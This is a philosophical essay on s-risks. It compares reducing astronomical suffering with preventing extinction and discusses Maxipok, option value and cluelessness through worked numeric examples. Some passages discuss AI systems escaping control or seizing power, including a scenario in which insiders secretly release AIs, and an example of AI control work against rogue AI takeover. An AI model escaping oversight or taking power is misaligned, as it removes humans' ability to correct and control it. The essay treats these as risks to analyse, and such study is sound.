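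Ignoring every outcome below some probability doesn't work either. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in 10,000, and an s-risk has a one-in-a-thousand chance but could happen in a hundred equally likely ways. Each way has a one-in-100,000 chance, so we would ignore the s-risk if we counted the ways separately but not if we counted them together. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule that adds up the chances of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. The s-risk would then count in full. But a risk just below the threshold would only break ties, while one just above it could outweigh every other consideration.

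Recklessness also has serious problems. A gamble might carry a half chance of 2 years of suffering, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected total, so the total is infinite. A reckless theory therefore counts the gamble as worse than any of its possible results, all of which are finite. Reckless theories also make any chance of infinite suffering, however small, more important than any finite amount. A reckless person might have to abandon work on ordinary s-risks to look for ways of preventing infinite ones. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* makes a similar point about infinite value, and doubts that all these tiny chances would cancel out.

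Some philosophers have looked for a middle position. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism that applies only to rescue cases and is compatible with ignoring some small probabilities. Preventing the creation of miserable beings may not count as a rescue. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* describes theories that let us give the worst possibilities more weight than their probability alone justifies. Someone who weighs risks this way could put s-risks first at a lower probability than our example requires.

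These puzzles matter most if the chance of an s-risk is minute, and defenders of s-risk reduction usually say that it isn't. They argue that even a 1% chance of astronomical stakes makes the expected stakes astronomical. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". But the 1% needs justification, and people have little practice in telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-100,000 chance when nothing similar has happened before. The ranking in our example reverses between those two probabilities. This uncertainty is a better reason for caution about the third premise than any general rule against small probabilities.

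### Abolishing the familiar causes of suffering

The main rival strategy is to abolish known kinds of suffering. David Pearce argued for a world without suffering in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). Supporters of this strategy don't need to estimate how likely the problem is, because factory farms, disease and poverty already exist. They can also see whether their efforts succeed, for example by counting the hens still in cages. If these causes of suffering persist, they could affect far more beings in the future than they do now.

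DiGiovanni gives two reasons for putting work on familiar suffering second. The first is that future people may do this work anyway. Health and life satisfaction have improved, people have come to care about more kinds of beings, and meat grown from cells could replace factory farming. If future people do take on this work, it is less urgent now than preventing a bad state from becoming permanent. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that meat consumption per person has risen for more than 50 years, and nobody can be sure that future people will want to help wild animals. Leaving the problem to them also does nothing for those who are suffering now.

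The second reason is that the future could become much worse than if familiar suffering continued forever. This is persuasive if typical futures stay small, but less so if a typical civilisation takes its harmful practices to other planets. If the typical future in our example contained 10^24 units of suffering instead of 10^21, abolishing that suffering would do more good than cutting the chance of the worst case by a hundredth, unless that chance was above one in ten.

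The two strategies also overlap. Persuading people to care about chickens might make them more willing to protect digital minds, and a political system that handles conflicts better could help in both ordinary and terrible futures. Baumann accepts only a moderate version of the third premise, and thinks s-risk work is valuable but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes* recommends spending a significant share of resources on the worst cases and the rest on other futures.

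## Reducing s-risks compared with preventing extinction

Preventing human extinction is the more popular cause among longtermists, and it competes with s-risk reduction for the same money and researchers. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few of the best futures would count as utopias on almost any moral view. Other good futures contain vast happiness along with some serious suffering, and the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Lowering the risk of extinction buys more tickets but often does little to improve those futures.

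### When survival passes the test

Suppose extinction would be painless and nothing would take our place, so that it is worth zero. Let H be the happiness we should expect if humanity survives, S the suffering we should expect, and k a moral view's exchange rate (how much happiness it requires to outweigh a unit of suffering). Survival is then worth H − kS, which is positive only if

H / S > k

Preventing extinction is good on a given view only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that view's exchange rate, meaning the units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. If we expect 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone with an exchange rate of 10 values survival at 100 − 10 = 90, while someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 values it at 100 − 1,000 = −900. They can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether preventing extinction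 is good. For someone who thinks happiness can never outweigh extreme suffering, no finite ratio is high enough unless the chance of such suffering is zero.

Althaus and Gloor treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally large when they estimate this ratio, and on that scale they expect more happiness than suffering. They add that the median future is less likely to be good, because a few unlikely scenarios account for most of the expected happiness. Suppose nine in ten futures contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, and the tenth contains 1,991 of happiness and 2 of suffering. The expected ratio of happiness to suffering is 100, although nine in ten futures contain more suffering than happiness.

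Survival can pass the test without being the top priority. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and survival would bring an expected 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. The same money could either raise the chance of survival by one percentage point or cut the expected suffering by 1%.

| Exchange rate | Value of raising the chance of survival | Value of cutting suffering |
|---|---|---|
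| 1 | 0.99 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | −9 | 8 |

The two projects do equal good at an exchange rate of about 56. Someone with an exchange rate of 90 would be glad for humanity to survive but should still spend the money on reducing suffering. If the money could cut suffering by 10% instead of 1%, the break-even rate would fall to about 11. Althaus and Gloor expect s-risk work to be unusually cheap because few people do it and the easiest opportunities are still open. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how much suffering a given sum prevents.

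Some ways of preventing extinction also affect how good the future would be if we survive. Disaster shelters might let a few survivors rebuild civilisation, but Althaus and Gloor worry that a rebuilt civilisation could have worse values and more dangerous arms races than ours. Greater global stability probably improves both the odds of survival and the quality of the future, and some work on AI safety may do the same. In *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive, one participant partly rejected the question because so much work affects both.

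### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom has proposed Maxipok as a rule of thumb for doing good impartially: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He once wrote that, for utilitarians who simply add up well-being and are neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026. They compare an action x with a baseline b, in which we waste the time or money. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The value that the action adds is

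(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is called the action's existential impact because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse when no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, new bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Overall, forming the government loses 4 units of value, but under Maxipok it should still be formed.

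The rule would still be sound if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or good to about the same degree, because then only the chance of getting a good one would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually become a nearly ideal one. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments that could be persuasive.

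Another argument is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as valuable as almost any other. A future would then be close to worthless unless people chose that use. MacAskill and Assadi don't know whether such a use exists, but point out that different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that want the best use control 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of its potential value. Raising their share to 31% would be an enormous improvement, even though it wouldn't prevent any catastrophe.

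Readers of *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the paper, defended Bostrom. One pointed out that Bostrom had called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", so a case in which it fails does not refute it, and argued that critics who want to replace it need a rule that works better in practice. The same reader suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so preventing them would count as preventing existential catastrophes. Another reader noted that if a vast number of groups divide up space, their differences may average out, leaving most futures in which we survive about equally good.

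A third reader pointed out that it is easier to cooperate on Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. This is a good reason not to replace Maxipok with a plan for the ideal society, but a weaker objection to reducing s-risks, because rivals who disagree about the ideal society can still agree that nobody should cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

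### Catastrophes worse than extinction

The two-part formula assigns every existential catastrophe a value of zero. This is convenient when the main worry is extinction. But neither an empty universe nor a universe full of torture is an OK outcome, so Maxipok gives us no reason to prefer the empty one.

To include s-risks, let C be the expected value of the future if an existential catastrophe happens. The value an action adds then has three parts:

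(P_x − P_b) × (K_b − C_b) + P_x × (K_x − K_b) + (1 − P_x) × (C_x − C_b)

The new third term measures how much the action improves the catastrophes that still happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and the future is worth 100 otherwise. Of the possible catastrophes, 99% leave an empty universe worth zero and 1% cause suffering worth −10,000, so C is −100. If we halve the chance that a catastrophe causes such suffering, C rises to −50 and the action is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5. The original formula would value this action at zero, because the action doesn't change P or K. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, without changing the mix of catastrophes, would be worth 0.01 × 200 = 2.

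Preventing an s-risk that isn't an existential catastrophe, such as the mistreatment of a small minority in a flourishing galaxy, raises K instead. The three-part formula still doesn't determine which project is best, since that depends on the numbers we put in, but using it keeps us from overlooking work that makes the worst outcomes less likely without making a good one more likely.

One reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, since people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader allowed an exception for suffering created as a threat, but the exception should be much wider. Animals in factory farms can't choose to die, and neither could Greta, the uploaded mind in Daniel's story. Even if a digital mind did end its life, its owner could restore it from a copy.

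### Keeping the option to decide later

According to the option-value argument, someone unsure whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive, because extinction is irreversible. If we survive, our descendants can learn more about ethics and the universe, and then decide what to do. DiGiovanni explains that, on this view, the chance of discovering better priorities makes up for temporarily neglecting what currently seems best.

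Suppose space settlement is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If we have to choose now, its expected value is zero. If our descendants could find out which is true, and would cancel the settlement if it was bad, the expected value would be 50.

However, this assumes that people in the bad case would be willing and able to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that people in a dystopia are very unlikely to have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully and change course. If they succeeded in only 5% of the bad cases, the average would fall from 50 to 2.5.

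DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen. Civilisations might spread out before humanity has thought carefully about its values, and the distances between them would make it hard to agree on preventing suffering. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans. In both cases people would lose the control that the option-value argument relies on, even though intelligent life would survive.

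Survival still has some option value despite this reply, because a humane but mistaken civilisation could correct itself, and some of its mistakes might involve great suffering. But anyone who wants to keep humanity's options open should also want to prevent a surviving civilisation from making permanent mistakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests temporarily banning claims to resources in space, and requiring governments to renew major treaties on space and digital rights so that they don't last by default. These measures would give people more time to reflect, whether or not they affected the risk of extinction.

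### Whether saving humanity is good for the victims

In 2021 DiGiovanni published a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. DiGiovanni argues in part that, for any world of blissful people, classical utilitarians must prefer some world that contains a huge population living in pure misery and enough other people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni takes this to support views on which some suffering can't be outweighed, but grants that every theory about the value of populations has some very unwelcome implication.

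The rest of the disagreement is about facts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humans die out, other beings may settle the same part of space and treat it worse. DiGiovanni turns this into a test for people who think human settlement would be bad. If others would replace us with probability p, saving humanity is better only if their settlement would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours. If p is 20%, that means more than five times as bad. Aliens might also arrive billions of years later, when they could reach less of the region that humans could have settled.

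Humans might also rescue suffering beings on other planets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that humans would relieve more suffering than they caused, assuming that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni thinks we should assume a ratio of at most 10 to 1, which is low enough to reverse their conclusion. Neither ratio is based on observation, and a fourfold change decides whether the rescues outweigh the harm, so the estimate is weak evidence for either side.

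DiGiovanni also has an argument aimed at people who give suffering no special weight. Many longtermists believe that a truly valuable future needs several things at once, such as happiness, freedom, knowledge and real relationships, but intense pain is bad on its own. If that is right, most imperfect futures will miss much of what is valuable but may still contain plenty of what is bad. The future could be good on average only if the rare excellent outcomes made up for the rest.

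In the 2025 paper on imposing risks without consent, Knutsson reaches a similar practical conclusion without estimating the average value of the future. For Knutsson, anyone who dies or suffers in an extinction is the victim of a personal disaster, like someone who dies in an accident. Ten billion such deaths are worse than ten million because there are more of them, but Knutsson doesn't think the absence of survivors makes them a different kind of wrong. Extinction would also prevent the happy lives that would have followed, but Knutsson doesn't regard their absence as a disaster.

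Knutsson's objection to risking some people's extreme suffering for the benefit of others also applies to preventing extinction. The victims of a terrible future would mostly be different people from those who would have lived in a good one, so most of them would not have benefited if the future had gone well. Knutsson also finds it morally troubling when a group protects its own existence and later people suffer as a result. The conclusion is that measures against extinction should generally reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it.

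Preventing extinction can increase the chance of an s-risk, because most s-risks can only happen if somebody survives to cause them. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of an s-risk if humanity survives, and that no s-risk can happen after extinction. The overall chance of an s-risk is then 0.9%. Halving the risk of extinction raises this to 0.95% if the chance of an s-risk given survival stays at 1%. To keep the overall chance at 0.9%, the same measure would also have to lower the chance given survival to about 0.947%.

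Preventing a world war might also reduce s-risks by making governments less hostile, whereas building a shelter probably would not. Knutsson recommends preventing the most dangerous conflicts, and suggests helping victims of aggression defend themselves so that aggressors gain less from future attacks. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and then spread suffering through space, preventing it could lower both extinction risk and s-risk.

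DiGiovanni's case could change with new evidence about aliens or a different exchange rate. For example, someone convinced that aliens would be a hundred times as cruel as humans would have a strong reason to save humanity. Knutsson's limit depends less on such averages, because large benefits to some people don't automatically justify a risk of torture for others. It appeals to people who distrust astronomical sums, but it leaves open how small an added risk must be to be acceptable. Ordinary medicine also saves people who will have descendants, some of whom may suffer terribly. Knutsson accepts that saving lives can create such risks and sensibly prefers measures that create little risk, but this preference isn't a precise rule.

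### Cooperating with people who want humanity to survive

Despite these arguments, s-risk researchers do not recommend working against human survival. DiGiovanni's critique explicitly rejects trying to make extinction more likely. Such attempts could cause disasters that leave survivors in a more violent world, and would badly damage the cause of reducing suffering. Moral uncertainty and common sense also count heavily against them. These reasons add to the replies to the older charge that some suffering-focused views imply we should destroy the world.

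People who give suffering no extra weight can face the same problem if they use a theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being worth −300. Its expected value is 60. A cautious person who treats the 10% chance as if it were 30% values survival at 70 − 90 = −20, and so would prefer extinction if nothing else mattered. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* finds that some such theories recommend hastening extinction. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theories or to limit what we may do to bring about good consequences.

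Althaus and Gloor recommend compromise because people who work on survival and people who work on s-risks have different aims but seldom need to obstruct each other. Suppose an AI company can choose between two safety plans, one that cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points and another that cuts it by 9.9 points and also halves the chance that the AI will ever carry out a threat to cause suffering. Someone who cares mostly about survival loses very little by choosing the second plan, while someone who cares mostly about s-risks gains a great deal. In return, s-risk researchers can support survival work and help with it where they have useful skills.

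If people trying to reduce s-risks and people trying to prevent extinction fought each other, they might cancel out each other's efforts. Althaus and Gloor point out that both groups also face people who don't care about the long-term future at all, and incentives that push everyone towards bad outcomes. They have a better chance of overcoming these problems if they work together.

One person can make a similar compromise between moral views they find plausible. Althaus and Gloor mention the "moral parliament", an imagined body in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to our confidence in it. The delegates bargain over what to do, so those with 20% of the seats can win some resources for their view's main concern without persuading the rest. Someone who is mostly a classical utilitarian might then spend some money on s-risks, and someone mostly focused on suffering might support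 some work to prevent extinction.

The common ground has limits. As Daniel notes, people who agree that suffering is worth preventing may still prioritise a flourishing future, and compromise can't remove that disagreement when one project has to lose funding. Compromise also works best when each side can see what the other is doing. Someone who would help humanity survive only in exchange for concessions would be a less reliable partner than someone who also thinks endangering other people is wrong.

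### The charge that concern for digital minds endangers humans

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Émile Torres argued that utilitarian concern for digital minds could endanger the humans already alive. Torres spent ten years in a movement that hopes to build superintelligence and spread digital minds through space, and now criticises it.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos filled with blissful AIs, even if they don't want humans to die out. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian employee might believe that this would deprive future AIs of immense happiness, and might secretly release AIs that could take power. Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence on AI development an "insider threat", and thinks the US government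 should block it once companies depend less on individual researchers.

The arithmetic behind this worry is sound. Newberry's figures allow for 10^30 digital lives in the Solar System. If releasing the AIs raised the chance of that future by one in a million, it would add 10^24 expected lives, over a hundred trillion times the number of people alive today. A utilitarian who counted every happy digital life equally, and considered nothing else, could accept a high risk to everyone on Earth. Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't rule this out either, because it covers threats to intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would include AIs that replaced us and flourished.

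Hendrycks has less evidence that people in the industry would act this way. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, but this figure does not come from a survey. Hendrycks also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy.

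In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) warns of a more gradual process, in which utilitarians at AI companies might persuade politicians to give AI systems moral standing. That standing would then be an excuse for putting human needs second. If the law counted each digital mind the same as a person, and there were a trillion of them, eight billion humans would make up less than 1% of the total. AI companies could also profit from this, since they decide how many copies of their systems to run.

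Many utilitarians would say their theory gives strong reasons to keep humans in control for now. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything, and if they can, their lives might be miserable. An AI that escaped control might pursue aims that have nothing to do with anyone's well-being. A mistaken handover of control could therefore destroy humanity and leave nothing of value, or cause suffering on an astronomical scale. These are good reasons against a reckless release today, but they would weaken if someone became confident that a particular AI was happy and kind.

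The charge applies less to s-risk reduction than to the pursuit of maximum happiness. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has little reason to sacrifice people to create blissful AIs. Knutsson's objection to risking extreme suffering for a pure benefit also counts against creating such AIs. A person worried about s-risks can protect digital minds by not creating vast numbers of them until we know whether they suffer.

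Torres's warning is still useful for deciding what protection digital minds should have. A law against tormenting them would place little burden on most people. But if the law also gave every copy a vote, or an equal claim to land and electricity, whoever made the most copies could outvote or outbid everyone else. Governments can ban the torment without granting these rights, much as they ban cruelty to animals without letting animals vote.

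Hendrycks proposes a rival theory called Eigenism, in which we weight each individual's well-being by how closely we are connected to them. Parents may then care more for their own child than for a stranger, and humanity need not let AIs replace it. Hendrycks says people could still extend moral consideration to AIs where appropriate. But the most likely victims of an s-risk are beings with few ties to anyone in power, such as copied digital workers or animals on distant planets. A theory that gives them little weight because they are distant or unfamiliar would support protecting humans from replacement but give people little reason to protect those victims.

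## Whether we can predict which actions reduce s-risks

Someone who wants to protect the victims of a possible s-risk still has to find an action that helps them. Persistent states are one answer to the worry that our influence on the future fades, but influence that lasts can also do harm for just as long. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we can't tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

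### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves starts with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and other people they meet, by a few seconds. If any of those people conceive a child that day, the delay will probably change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do then becomes an effect of helping the old lady, and these effects matter far more than her safe crossing.

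The good and bad effects are very unlikely to balance exactly. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or remove one unit of value, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and this gap grows with the number of effects. The chance that helping the old lady does more good than harm is therefore only about 50%.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless for anyone who compares actions by expected value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities cancel in expectation, so her safe crossing is still a reason to help.

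This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Unrestricted, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose we know only that a book's cover is a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if we list ten colours, it is a tenth. Greaves concludes that the principle holds only in some cases, including exactly matching stories like the two about the dictator.

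Complex cluelessness arises when we have some reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign funding might also make governments less inclined to provide healthcare themselves. The opposing arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

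*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The boundary is certainly blurred, since even helping the old lady cross the road has a systematic effect if it keeps a line of cars waiting with their engines running.

Attempts to reduce s-risks usually involve the complex kind of uncertainty. A campaign for the welfare of digital minds might stop people from mistreating them, but it might also make people sympathise with AI systems that try to seize power, and so help those systems succeed.

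### When two actions have no ranking

Suppose the campaign prevents 100 units of suffering if it works as intended and causes 60 if it backfires. If the chance that it works is p, the expected amount of suffering it prevents is

100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

The campaign is better than doing nothing if p is above 37.5%, so someone who settles on a single value for p can always decide. But if the evidence supports anything from 30% to 60% equally well, choosing one number seems arbitrary. Greaves explores the idea that we should then keep the whole range, an approach called imprecise probabilities.

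The table also includes an improved campaign, which is the same except that it prevents one extra unit of suffering whatever happens.

| Chance that the campaign works | Campaign | Improved campaign | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −12 | −11 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| 60% | 36 | 37 | 0 |

The improved campaign is better than the original at every probability, so we can rank those two. We can't rank either against doing nothing, because the ranking depends on which probability we use. This doesn't mean that the original campaign and doing nothing are equally good. If they were, the improved campaign's one extra unit would make it better than doing nothing, but we can't rank it above doing nothing.

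Greaves considers a rule under which an action is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the original campaign and doing nothing are the only options, both are permissible. Greaves doubts that this rule explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, since people happily pick at random between two options they know to be equally good. Greaves's most promising explanation is that there is no definite fact about which action is permissible, but the person still has to choose.

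### Outcomes nobody has thought of

This example lists everything that could happen. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that we can't do this for the far future. Nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes, and we can describe others only vaguely. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything into paperclips and one that leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness.

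In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. Those people might have backed the violent spread of Christianity, and they probably would not have thought of the enormous benefits of science.

We could add a category to our calculations for everything we haven't thought of, but we would still have to decide how it affects each action. The possibilities we know about are a poor guide to the others because they are not a random sample. DiGiovanni notes that people who like to take action may more readily think of ways an intervention could succeed, while cautious people may notice ways it could fail. Which possibilities we know about also depends on our friends and what we happen to read.

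If we discovered a new way in which the campaign for digital minds could backfire, that would be some evidence that other undiscovered dangers exist, but it is very unclear how much. A reader of DiGiovanni's later work replied that if new information shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests biases in different directions, and that we don't know how to combine it.

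According to DiGiovanni, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details. DiGiovanni argues that no action we could now take meets this standard when we count its effects on everyone, everywhere and at all times.

### Aiming at events that will soon be decided

In the beginner's guide to s-risks, DiGiovanni suggests two approaches that might avoid cluelessness. One is to influence which persistent state the world enters. If that will be decided within a few decades, we don't have to predict how our action will play out over millions of years. We only have to know which state is more prone to s-risks and how to make it less likely. DiGiovanni accepts that both may be very hard to know.

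DiGiovanni's later work tests this approach on AI control, which means preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. In the example, either rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans take power and settle space, or something else happens. In one version, AI control work lowers the chance that rogue AI takes power by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of benevolent human rule by 1 point, malevolent human rule by 0.1 points, and something else by 0.9 points.

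Let rogue AI be worth 0.7, malevolent rule −0.2 and the remaining possibilities zero. If benevolent rule is worth 2, the work adds

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = 0.0058

If benevolent rule is worth only 0.2, the same work loses 0.0122. DiGiovanni thinks we know too little to rule out either value. For example, humans might be more stubborn than AI systems about changing their moral views, or less willing to cooperate.

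DiGiovanni acknowledges that these numbers are invented. They show how the result could change sign, but it would take a separate argument to show that it is reasonable to expect benevolent people to do so much worse than rogue AI.

Someone who cares only about reducing suffering can compare futures more easily because they don't have to weigh suffering against knowledge or happiness. Some pairs of futures are then easy to rank. For example, a galaxy under a sadistic ruler contains more suffering than one of the same size whose rulers effectively ban torture. But today we can usually only influence choices between broader categories, such as human rule and AI rule. Humans might care more about preventing suffering, but they might also want revenge or spread wildlife to other planets. An indifferent AI would do neither, but it might run vast numbers of programs that suffer.

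Even if we knew which state was worse, we might not know how to avoid it. DiGiovanni calls the requirement to know which state is worse outcome robustness. The second requirement, implementation robustness, is that an action must move the world in the intended direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

### Leaving the decision to later people

The guide's second approach is to help later generations, who will know more about which s-risks are close. We could save money for them, do research or encourage useful moral norms.

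Invested money can last for centuries. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out over two centuries. Greaves and MacAskill report that by 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Greaves and Tarsney think that saving a little more for future altruists would probably be an improvement, although governments might seize the money or later trustees might spend it badly.

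A fund like Franklin's would do little about s-risks if AI lets somebody gain permanent power within a few decades, because most of the fund's growth would come too late. Knowledge and money are also useful for almost any purpose, including cruel ones. To equip our successors well, we have to know that people who want to prevent suffering will benefit more than those who would cause it.

DiGiovanni's guide suggests promoting norms against actions that risk causing immense suffering. This needs less foresight than most plans, since people can refuse to take such risks whatever technology they have. But the norm will help only if it lasts until the important decisions are made and if the people making them accept it.

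### Choosing what looks good on many models

A third response is to choose actions that look good on many different forecasts and moral views, which are often called robust. In the earlier table, an action that prevents one unit of suffering for certain is robustly better than doing nothing. But it isn't robustly better than the campaign, which prevents 36 units in expectation if its chance of success is 60%. When some actions can't be ranked against each other, we can know that an action does good without having a reason to prefer it to one that might do harm.

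Several models can also leave out the same danger because nobody has thought of it, and their agreement is then no evidence about that danger.

We might instead look for strategies that have worked well in the past. Tomasik suggests imagining an altruist in 1800, who could not have predicted the next two centuries but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and better institutions would help. The same goals may be good choices now. History gives some evidence for them, but that evidence comes from one planet and mostly concerns human beings. DiGiovanni doubts that methods which worked there will also work for a civilisation of digital minds spread across the galaxy. Weak evidence for these goals may also not be enough to favour them, just as preventing one extra unit of suffering didn't make the improved campaign better than doing nothing.

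### A treaty on space settlement

Suppose governments are negotiating a treaty on space settlement that would protect digital minds and resolve rival claims to territory. Protecting digital minds should make settlers less likely to cause an s-risk, but resolving territorial claims could make settlement itself more likely. Greaves and Tarsney suggest legal agreements of this kind as a way to encourage settlement, which they think may be one of the few promising ways to improve the far future apart from preventing existential catastrophes.

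More space settlement could reduce suffering or increase it. Settlers might help wild animals on other planets, if there are any, but settlement would also greatly increase the number of beings who could suffer. Timing affects both possibilities because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year.

Let s be the chance that settlement happens, q the chance that it leads to an s-risk, and h the share of wild-animal suffering that settlers would relieve. Suppose an s-risk would contain 100,000 units of suffering, and animals on the planets within reach will otherwise suffer 1,000. Settlement then adds an expected

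s × (100,000q − 1,000h)

units of suffering. Without the treaty, s is 40% and q is 1%. The treaty lowers q to 0.8%, but nobody knows how much it would raise s.

| Share of wild-animal suffering relieved | No treaty | Treaty, with a 45% chance of settlement | Treaty, with a 60% chance of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 200 | 135 | 180 |
| A tenth | 360 | 315 | 420 |
| None | 400 | 360 | 480 |

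If the treaty raises the chance of settlement only to 45%, it reduces expected suffering in all three cases. If it raises the chance to 60%, it reduces expected suffering only when settlers relieve a large share of the suffering they find. The treaty makes each settlement safer but also makes settlement more likely, so if settlers relieve no suffering, it increases expected suffering once the chance of settlement passes 50%.

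We can use the table without knowing whether space settlement is good. Settlement adds suffering in every row, yet the treaty still helps in four of the six cases. But we do have to know how the treaty would affect the chance of settlement, and governments could reasonably disagree about that. The negotiators could leave out the part about territory so that the treaty encourages settlement less. The table would still omit some effects, such as what a future tyrant could do with the ships that governments build to enforce the treaty. Anyone who also values happiness would have to add the happy lives that settlement makes possible.

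### Present suffering or no verdict at all

Sceptics draw two conclusions from cases like this. One is that we should ignore the effects we are clueless about and act on those we can foresee. If a campaign gets hens out of cages, we know it helps the hens. We don't know whether it makes an s-risk more or less likely, so on this view its far-future effects give us no reason for or against it. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also titled *Cluelessness*, writes that people who reason this way should arguably put near-term causes first.

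This approach doesn't solve the problem Greaves described, because bednets are a near-term cause and their unknown effects may still be larger than the known ones. DiGiovanni also objects that the way we separate the two groups is arbitrary. Someone could instead keep one way the campaign might affect a vast future population and ignore everything else, including the benefit to the hens. Supporters of near-term causes therefore need a reason to single out near-term effects. The best reason is probably that we have direct evidence for them, but direct evidence of a near-term benefit isn't evidence that the action does good overall.

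The other conclusion, which DiGiovanni favours, is to suspend judgement. If we consider only the total consequences for everyone, we have no reason to prefer any available action to any other. This is different from believing that all actions are equally good. When we suspend judgement, we can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, so a person might still help the hens because they are suffering now.

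In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni suggests that we need much less knowledge to justify refraining from an evil act than to justify trying to do good. If so, part of the concern about s-risks still applies even if we can't predict which actions reduce them. Knutsson's objection to risking some people's extreme suffering for other people's pleasure doesn't depend on adding up all the consequences, so it could still give a company a reason not to create a trillion minds that might be in agony.

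### Replies to the sceptics

Greaves and MacAskill name cluelessness as one of the weakest points in their case for longtermism, but they don't think it defeats that case. They think it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. They would deal with unawareness by adding a category for the possibilities we haven't thought of. Learning more might change our minds, they argue, but that is true of every decision, and we can still choose reasonably with the information we have.

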